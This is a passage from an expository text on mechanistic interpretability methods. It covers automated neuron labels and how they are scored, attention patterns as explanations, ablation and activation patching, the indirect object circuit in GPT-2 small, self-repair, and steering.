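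Most of the labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, and lower scores in deeper layers and larger models. OpenAI also searched layer 10 for directions across neurons that GPT-4 could describe better, and these averaged 0.718. The higher average fits the idea that concepts lie along such directions, but some improvement was inevitable because the search adjusted each direction to raise its score.

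### How a wrong label can score well

Suppose we record a neuron on a million tokens of text and find it active on 200 of them. Its 20 strongest activations are all on days of the week, in phrases like "on Monday", so it gets the label "days of the week". The text contains 150 names of days. The neuron is active on the 90 that follow the word "on" and inactive on the other 60. Its remaining 110 activations are weaker and fall on other words after "on", such as "Google". (The counts are invented, but Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found a neuron in GPT-2 XL with this label that behaves much like this.)

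We can treat the label as a prediction that the neuron is active on names of days and nowhere else. Precision is then the share of day names on which the neuron is active, and recall is the share of the neuron's activations that occur on day names.

precision = 90 / 150 = 0.60

recall = 90 / 200 = 0.45

Suppose we look only at the neuron's 20 strongest activations. All of them fit the label, so recall seems perfect. We can't calculate precision because the sample has no tokens on which the neuron was inactive.

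Adding 20 random tokens hardly helps. They have about a 0.1% chance of including one of the 60 days on which the neuron was inactive, and about a 0.2% chance of including one of the 110 activations on other words. Checking all 40 tokens would therefore almost certainly reveal no mistakes, although the label is wrong for 40% of the days and misses more than half of the activations.

OpenAI's scores could miss that a label was too broad. According to Huang and colleagues, they used ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Their example is a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Few random texts contain "2001", so the label can easily get a perfect score even though its precision is 0.5.

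### Newer ways to write and score labels

Finding recall errors requires looking at weaker activations as well as the strongest. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 study of image models, found that neurons can have roles that their highest activations don't reveal. Finding precision errors requires texts that fit the label, or nearly do, but don't activate the neuron.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure with both safeguards. For each feature, a language model sees up to ten passages with top activations and five from each quarter of the activation range, and writes a one-sentence description. The test uses passages from different articles, including random ones on which the feature is inactive and harder ones on which it is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. Two models from different companies write descriptions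 and test each other's.

Scoring has also become cheaper. A simulator has to predict a number for every token, but in a method called detection, the scoring model only classifies whole passages by whether the feature is active anywhere in them. In a related method, fuzzing, some tokens are marked and the model classifies whether they fit the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and the use of open models together cut the cost about 150-fold. EleutherAI, the research group that developed this approach, also criticises simulation for favouring broad labels. If a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a simulator given the label "stop" could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

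A single label is often inadequate for a polysemantic neuron, however carefully the label is scored. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a neuron's activations into several meanings, writes a description of each, and revises the descriptions after checking them against the activations. These descriptions predicted activations better than those from methods that write one description in a single pass.

These changes help labels describe more accurately when a neuron or feature is active. Feldhus and Kopf list some methods that also test how a neuron or feature affects the output, for example by raising a feature's activation and checking whether the model's text changes to match the label. Such tests require changing the model's activations, not just recording them.

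### Testing OpenAI's labels on new sentences and in the model

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels chosen at random from OpenAI's best, those that had scored at least 0.8. In their "observational mode", they read each label as the claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. To look for precision errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each. To look for recall errors, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the label.

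On average, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. So the labels contained information, but a neuron was inactive on about a third of the inputs that fitted its label, and half of its activations were on inputs that did not fit it. Among these 300 labels, those that scored higher on OpenAI's method did not have higher F1 scores (correlation −0.1).

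Some of the errors are easy to miss. One neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers swapped each adjective for its opposite, so that a "negligible impact" became a "drastic impact", the neuron was about as active as before. It seems to have responded to the size of a change, whether small or large.

The test is strict because it counts a barely positive activation the same as a strong one. OpenAI had said only that its high-scoring labels accounted for most of a neuron's *top* activations, and a label can do that and still fail this test. But people who read "this neuron detects days of the week" will usually assume that the label describes more than the neuron's strongest few activations.

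In the interventional mode, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses a neuron's activation to carry the concept in its label. For a neuron labelled "years", for example, they run the model on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with the value it has when the year is 2000. If the activation carries the year, the model should answer "2001". They ran such experiments with numbers, verb tenses, capital cities and other subjects. They swapped the activations of groups of neurons of various sizes, chosen by OpenAI's labels and scores, at random, or by how closely their recorded activations followed the relevant words.

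Neurons chosen by OpenAI's labels did about as well as random ones, except for numbers, where they did better than chance but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer in the predicted way in any task.

So a person who used GPT-4's labels to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well by picking them at random. The recordings that GPT-4 labelled were more useful than the labels. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the target words accounted for about 80% of the causal effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers had to swap the neurons' activations to learn that they mattered.

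### Labels that depend on the dataset

Every label also depends on the texts it came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. Those from a collection of novels were sentences like "I take Kellan's business card from my pocket and stretch it over to Realm." Each set looks consistent, and a researcher who saw only one might have given the neuron a confident label.

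The researchers then had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets, without telling them whether the sentences were random or had strongly activated a neuron. Both annotators of a set found a pattern in 80% of the high-activation sets, but in only 14% of the random sets. However, the patterns for a given neuron changed from dataset to dataset, and the 25 neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

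Random directions in BERT's activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets of top-activating sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT computes for a sentence. There is less reason to expect these coordinates to be special than the hidden units of an MLP block, which makes the result less surprising.

The paper's explanation for the changing patterns could apply to MLP neurons too. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents anything. The pattern changes with the dataset because each dataset has different sentences at the edge of its region.

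Some relationships did hold across datasets. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed the same kind of trend in all four datasets. They therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. A label may be accurate for the kind of text it was based on, but we have little reason to trust it on other kinds.

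### Good scores from random networks

A label's high score on new texts of several kinds does not show that the feature is something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the ordinary models and of versions that had learned little or nothing. Some of these versions had Pythia's initial weights, before any training. In others, the researchers had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

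Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and test them by fuzzing. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen correct example a higher score than an incorrect one (0.5 is chance). In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

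The labels from random networks can be correct. In the untrained version of the largest Pythia model, one feature was active on the word "papers" and was labelled accordingly. A random network still gives "papers" the same starting vector every time, and enough of this vector survives the random layers for an autoencoder to find it. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores dropped nearly to chance.

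The random and trained networks differed in ways that the average scores did not show. Features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these also had labels that scored well. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely training an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model as well and comparing the results. If the copy's features score just as well, a high score is not evidence that training produced the features.

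A second control concerns the scoring test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. In tests of features from GPT-2 small, passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. Chen wrote a rule that ignores both the label and the text and only counts the marks. Given the number of marks on the inactive passages, the rule achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of active and inactive passages classified correctly) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

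The language models don't seem to have counted marks, since the one Chen tested performed about the same without this clue. In another test, on passages without such clues, a scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels. So labels help predict activations. But a score of 0.838 means little until we know what score is possible without reading the label, and Chen proposes that researchers always report both scores.

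### Attention patterns as explanations

The obvious thing to record from an attention head is its attention pattern, which is easy to display as highlighted words. People often read the highlighted words as the reason for an output. They might say, for example, that a model judged a film review negative because it attended to "waste". Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top.

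First, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, and how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in the word's input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews, the average τ was about 0.3 with deletion and 0.37 with sensitivity. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, agreement with sensitivity rose to about 0.65. This makes sense, because in a recurrent network, as in the later layers of a transformer, the vector at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words.

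They also looked for different attention patterns that would give the same prediction. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but a pattern that attended mostly to "was" gave the same prediction of 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative. Randomly shuffling the attention weights typically changed this prediction by only 0.006. They concluded that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting "waste" was misleading.

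Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the argument from alternative patterns. They argued that an attention pattern may be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. The alternative patterns also didn't come from any trained model, because Jain and Wallace had fitted each one to a single text after disconnecting the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them.

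Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. When they forced the networks to attend equally to every position, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for identifying diabetes from hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. It is therefore unsurprising that the attention pattern in the news task could be changed without changing the prediction.

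They next trained whole networks to make the same predictions as the originals with attention patterns as different as possible. This was harder than finding a new pattern for one text, though it could be done. They compared the patterns by using them as fixed weights in a simple network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, the F1 score was 0.905 with the original patterns, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative patterns. The original patterns were also clearly better in two of the other three tasks, and in the third there was no difference. The ordinary patterns therefore contain information about which words matter, so Jain and Wallace's title is too strong.

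This doesn't show that the network classified the review as negative *because* it attended to "waste". That is an activation claim, and it needs a comparison. It is false compared with the pattern that attends to "was", because the prediction would have been the same. It may be true compared with some other pattern, but we can't tell from the highlights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how this dispute led researchers to change or remove heads, and to use attention patterns mainly as a source of hypotheses.

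An accurate label for a neuron may not explain what the model uses the neuron for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Its recorded activations could be identical in both cases, so they can establish only that the neuron is active on full stops, at least in the kinds of text that researchers have checked.

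## Evidence from removing or replacing activations

Researchers can test what the model uses its full-stop neuron for by overwriting the neuron's activation while the model runs and seeing what changes. In Pearl's terms, this is an intervention. The effect is always the difference between a run with the component's original activation and a run with the replacement, so it depends on which replacement the researchers choose.

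### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The simplest replacement is zero, which removes everything the component adds, including anything it adds on every input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call zero arbitrary because later components may depend on the component's usual output as a fixed offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

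Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs, which removes what varies across that set and keeps what is constant. Resampling ablation replaces the activation with the component's activation on one other input. Researchers often repeat this with several inputs because a single one can give an odd result.

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of every name and another 3 to the logit of the correct name. We ablate the head on a prompt where the answer is "Mary" and the other candidate is "John", replacing its output with its mean over a set of prompts in which each name is the answer half the time.

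| Replacement | Head adds to "Mary" | Head adds to "John" | Change in "Mary" logit | Change in lead of "Mary" over "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −7 | −3 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 5.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Value from a "John" prompt | 4 | 7 | −3 | −6 |

All three results are correct. The zero row compares the head's output with no output, so it includes the head's general preference for names. The other two rows leave that preference in place and measure only the head's contribution to choosing between the names.

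Each kind of ablation tests an activation claim when it is run on a single prompt, and the replacement value serves as the comparison value. Repeating the ablation over many prompts of the same kind can also support a component claim about prompts of that kind.

### Activation patching and path patching

Resampling is one direction of a more general method, activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted one). Researchers run the model on both and record the activations. They then run the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied from the clean run, and check whether the model moves towards "Paris". The usual measure is the logit difference, D, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome":

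share restored = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

If D is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the share is 6/8, or 0.75. A patch that only removed the model's preference between the cities would bring D to 0 and score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 is weaker evidence than it seems.

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a model outputs "Paris" if either of two heads signals the Eiffel Tower. Restoring one head brings the answer back, but corrupting one head does not change the answer. If both signals are required, restoring one head does not bring the answer back, but corrupting one removes it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a head that matters.

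Both directions of patching test whether an activation made a difference compared with its value on the other prompt, so they miss the effects of anything the two prompts have in common. For example, a head that detects English text has much the same activation on two English prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

Patching a head changes the input of everything after it, so the result doesn't tell us by which route the head affected the output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a route from a sending head to a chosen receiver, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream:

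1. Run the model on the original prompt and on another prompt, and record the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation taken from the other prompt and all other heads frozen at their original activations. Let the MLPs recalculate.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

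On one pair of prompts, this tests whether the sender's activation made a difference through that receiver. The average result over hundreds of pairs is evidence for a component claim about which heads feed into which others.

### The indirect object study

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and things. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

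The replacement values came from prompts that used the same templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but repeat no name, so they have no single right answer. The experiments can therefore show how the model predicts one name over the other, but not how it predicts that the next word should be a name.

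A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The researchers traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Number of heads | Role on these prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
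| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S is the subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |

The analysis worked backwards from the output. Path patching from every head to the final residual stream identified three heads that substantially raised the logit difference and two that lowered it. The three heads that raised it attended to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

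To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the vectors for names after the first MLP block and multiplied them by each head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. The original name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Because this test uses the weights, it supports a claim about the heads themselves that doesn't depend on what they attended to. The two negative heads scored 98% on the same test with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

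Next they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, they found the four S-inhibition heads, which attend from the last word to the second "John". When the researchers replaced what these heads sent to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated or where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers copied in these heads' activations from prompts with other names, with the names in swapped positions, or both. The results fit a simple formula with an average error of 7%:

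logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if reversed, and t is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if reversed. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than the name does. With both reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

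The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their activations with ones from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. On random tokens repeated twice, two of the four induction heads clearly copied the next word, as in the "Novak" example, but on the name prompts their effect comes from the position they pass on.

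Wang and colleagues also reasoned that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors, and it did. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting the same sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

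The study did not explain the role of the MLP blocks, which is a large gap. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

After finding the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effects as backup name movers. In the intact model, four behaved much like weak name movers, two copied both names, and two attended mostly to the subject. The negative name movers also changed, and one began to raise the logit difference.

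A circuit without the backup heads would have seemed to explain the behaviour perfectly well. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is mean-ablated. (The backslash below means "without".)

Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, and people usually cite this as 87% faithfulness.

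Completeness requires that circuit and model stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either works. The first alone is perfectly faithful. If K is the whole of that circuit, though, C \ K is empty and fails, while M \ K still succeeds because of the second.

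Minimality requires that every head v in the circuit be of some use. There must be a set K of other heads such that

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. K is necessary because of redundancy: a backup head looks useless until the name movers are gone.

Every head in the circuit passed the last test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit did worst on completeness. It stayed close to the model when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the worst subset, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads would have looked better on faithfulness alone, with a gap of only 0.1, but it failed the easier completeness tests.

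More recent work often uses simpler, normalised scores, which Arora and colleagues give as

faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

completeness = [F(M \ C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

where F(∅) is the result when every component is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a lower completeness score is better. In the model with two identical circuits, either one scores 1 on both. This version removes only the circuit as a whole, so it doesn't look for awkward subsets as Wang and colleagues did.

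### Self-repair

The backup heads are a case of self-repair, in which later components make up for one that has been ablated. A model with two components is enough to show the difficulty:

output = h₁ + h₂, where h₂ = max(0, 5 − h₁)

If h₁ is 5, then h₂ is 0 and the output is 5. When we set h₁ to 0, h₂ rises to 5 and the output is still 5. The direct effect of h₁, with h₂ held at 0, is 5, but its total effect, with h₂ allowed to change, is 0. Resampling h₁ doesn't help, because if we replace it with 3, h₂ becomes 2 and the output stays at 5. Ablating h₂ alone also changes nothing, because it was already 0. If we tested one component at a time, we would conclude that neither matters, although setting both to zero removes the whole output.

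The activation claim, that the output was 5 because h₁ was 5, is false if we let h₂ respond, since the output would have been 5 anyway. It is true if we hold h₂ at its actual value. As with the removed kidney, the lack of a total effect doesn't show that the component was idle. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the theory of actual causation associated with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. That theory lets us hold other variables at their actual values when we ask what caused an event, so it would count h₁ as a cause here.

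McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

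When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer's logit. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was gone. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind's model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

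Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found in models of several families and sizes, but it varied widely around its average. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another, so that the model did better without the head.

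Part of the repair comes from the rescaling before the unembedding. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, and the model divides by a number proportional to its length, so everything else in the vector grows. Let S be that number before the ablation and S′ after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The logit falls by less than 0.5 even though no other component has changed its output. By a rough estimate, rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

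Individual neurons also compensate when a head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. Many such neurons normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons compensate on different prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

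This last mechanism of self-repair operates even when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in ordinary runs of five out of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The vectors that two neighbouring layers add have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When the researchers changed how much one layer added, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction. The pattern was absent early in training and grew later. In such models, ablating a layer also removes the correction the next layer would have made, so the ablated layer's total effect will tend to be smaller than its direct effect. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2, so the backup name movers need another explanation.

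Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that many components respond to whatever the residual stream still lacks. On this view, an earlier head that copies a name also signals that the name has been copied. If that head is removed, so is the signal, and a later head with the same ability copies the name instead. Backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, which is consistent with this idea. However, induction and previous-token heads don't seem to have such backups.

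Repair is only a limited problem in practice when the goal is to identify which heads belong in a circuit. It is usually partial, and a few heads have such large effects compared with the rest that they are easy to identify even when ablation understates those effects. Repair is a serious problem when judging borderline heads or measuring how much a component contributed to an output.

### Lesions in songbirds

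Neuroscientists have a similar problem with lesions. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied a brain area called Nif in zebra finches. Temporarily switching it off severely degraded the birds' courtship song, which suggests that they need Nif to sing. But when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif, the song recovered by itself, which suggests that the birds can sing without it. Silencing Nif also disturbed HVC, an area that receives signals from it, and after a lesion this disturbance passed within days.

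*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to self-repair after head ablation. In both cases, the measured effect mixes what the part does with how the rest of the system reacts. The comparison needs some care because temporary silencing made Nif look more important for song than it was, while self-repair makes a head look less important. A language model also has no time to recover, since its weights stay the same and any compensation happens within the same run. Temporary silencing is more like ablations that harm a model by disrupting later components.

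Eye movements offer a better parallel for the backup heads. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, two areas of the primate brain can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying one area causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

### States the model never reaches

A more basic objection is that ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so the output may change because they process the state badly rather than because the model has lost whatever the component did.

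Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they compared two ways of corrupting the second "John" in the indirect object task. They either replaced it with "Mary", which gives another ordinary sentence with the roles reversed, or added random noise to its vector. After the swap, the name movers attended to the new right answer as they normally would. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21, compared with 0.58 for the right name in clean runs). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' activations brought back the full logit difference after the swap, but only about half of it with noise. Noise also made one duplicate-token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

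Researchers usually respond by resampling, so that each replacement is a value the component actually takes. This is a clear improvement on zero or noise. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined in a small model, zero ablation reduced the final rescaling factor on all the tokens where the head mattered most, and resampling reduced it on about 91% of them. But pairing a head's activation from one text with everything else from another may still create a combination that no text produces. Choosing two prompts that differ in a single word reduces this problem but limits the claim to that difference. Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the rescaling factor, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

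Ablating components in groups accounts for redundancy. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one, so a head's importance depends on the other heads. However, the number of possible groups is enormous, and removing more components may push the model further from its normal states. A large effect from removing a group also doesn't establish what any one member contributes.

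### Scores that depend on the method

A third reply is to use several methods and report all the results, which often disagree. In the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda found that swapping words and adding noise made different heads stand out. When they corrupted the second "John", no combination of corruption and measure that they tried found more than one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary", which traces different information through the model, almost every method found all three.

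The choice of output measure also matters. After the swap, the model gave the original correct answer an average probability of only 0.03. A negative name mover lowers that probability, but it can't fall below zero, so measuring probability failed to identify one of the two negative heads. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005, and neither head was identified. Measuring the logit difference identified both heads in each case because logits have no lower limit. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using logit differences and swapping words where possible.

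Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in any ablation of a circuit: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace the activations with, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

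They then retested the indirect object circuit. The 87% score came from mean-ablating the other heads while distinguishing between token positions. Resampling gave lower scores, as did ablating at every position. Cutting connections instead of heads gave higher scores, with a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model's did. This result was the most damaging because Wang and colleagues had proposed a circuit made up of connections at particular positions. Some other combinations of these methods gave scores below 0%.

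The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages, and found that on many single prompts the circuit was far from matching the model. The 87% is an average, so it is little help in explaining why the model wrote "Mary" on one prompt.

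The methods can disagree even when all of them are accurate. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and makes the model fail, which puts the connection in the circuit. Resampling leaves the connection out, because it replaces the information with identical information and nothing changes. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all based on resampling, had earlier seemed to make mistakes on this model, but Miller and colleagues found that all three had recovered exactly the circuit that resampling requires.

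The position signal raises the same problem as the neuron whose activation was always 2, but on a larger scale. It belongs in the explanation only if keeping track of position is part of the behaviour being explained, and the researcher decides that by choosing the replacement value.

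## Evidence from amplifying a neuron or feature

Ablation shows what a model does without a component's usual contribution. Researchers can also amplify a neuron or feature, often far beyond its normal range, and see how the model's text changes. They call this steering, and it has produced some of the best-known demonstrations in the field.

### How steering works

One way to steer is to clamp an activation, which means holding it at a chosen value c at every token while the model writes. If a neuron would otherwise have had the activation a, and w is its output vector, clamping changes the residual stream h to

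h′ = h + (c − a) × w

For an SAE feature, its activation f takes the place of a and its direction d the place of w. The other way is to add the direction at a fixed strength s, however active the feature already is:

h′ = h + s × d

A simple way to get the vector without a neuron or an autoencoder is difference in means, which averages the activations on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't.

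The effect of amplifying a feature depends heavily on the strength used. Suppose the residual stream has length 60, and an inactive feature has a direction of length 1 and a maximum activation of 8 on ordinary text. Clamping the feature to ten times that maximum adds a vector of length 80. If the two vectors are at right angles, the new stream has length √(60² + 80²) = 100. The next block rescales its input to a standard length, which reduces everything the model had already computed to 60% of its former strength. This is probably one reason heavily steered models ramble or ignore the question. A steering experiment therefore has to measure both whether the intended behaviour appears and what else gets worse.

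### The sentiment neuron and the Golden Gate Bridge

In an early case from 2017, before transformers, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A threshold on a single unit classified 92.3% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they held this unit's value high or low while the network generated text, it wrote positive or negative reviews. The steering and classification results agree well, but the researchers illustrated the steering with sample reviews and did not measure how often it worked.

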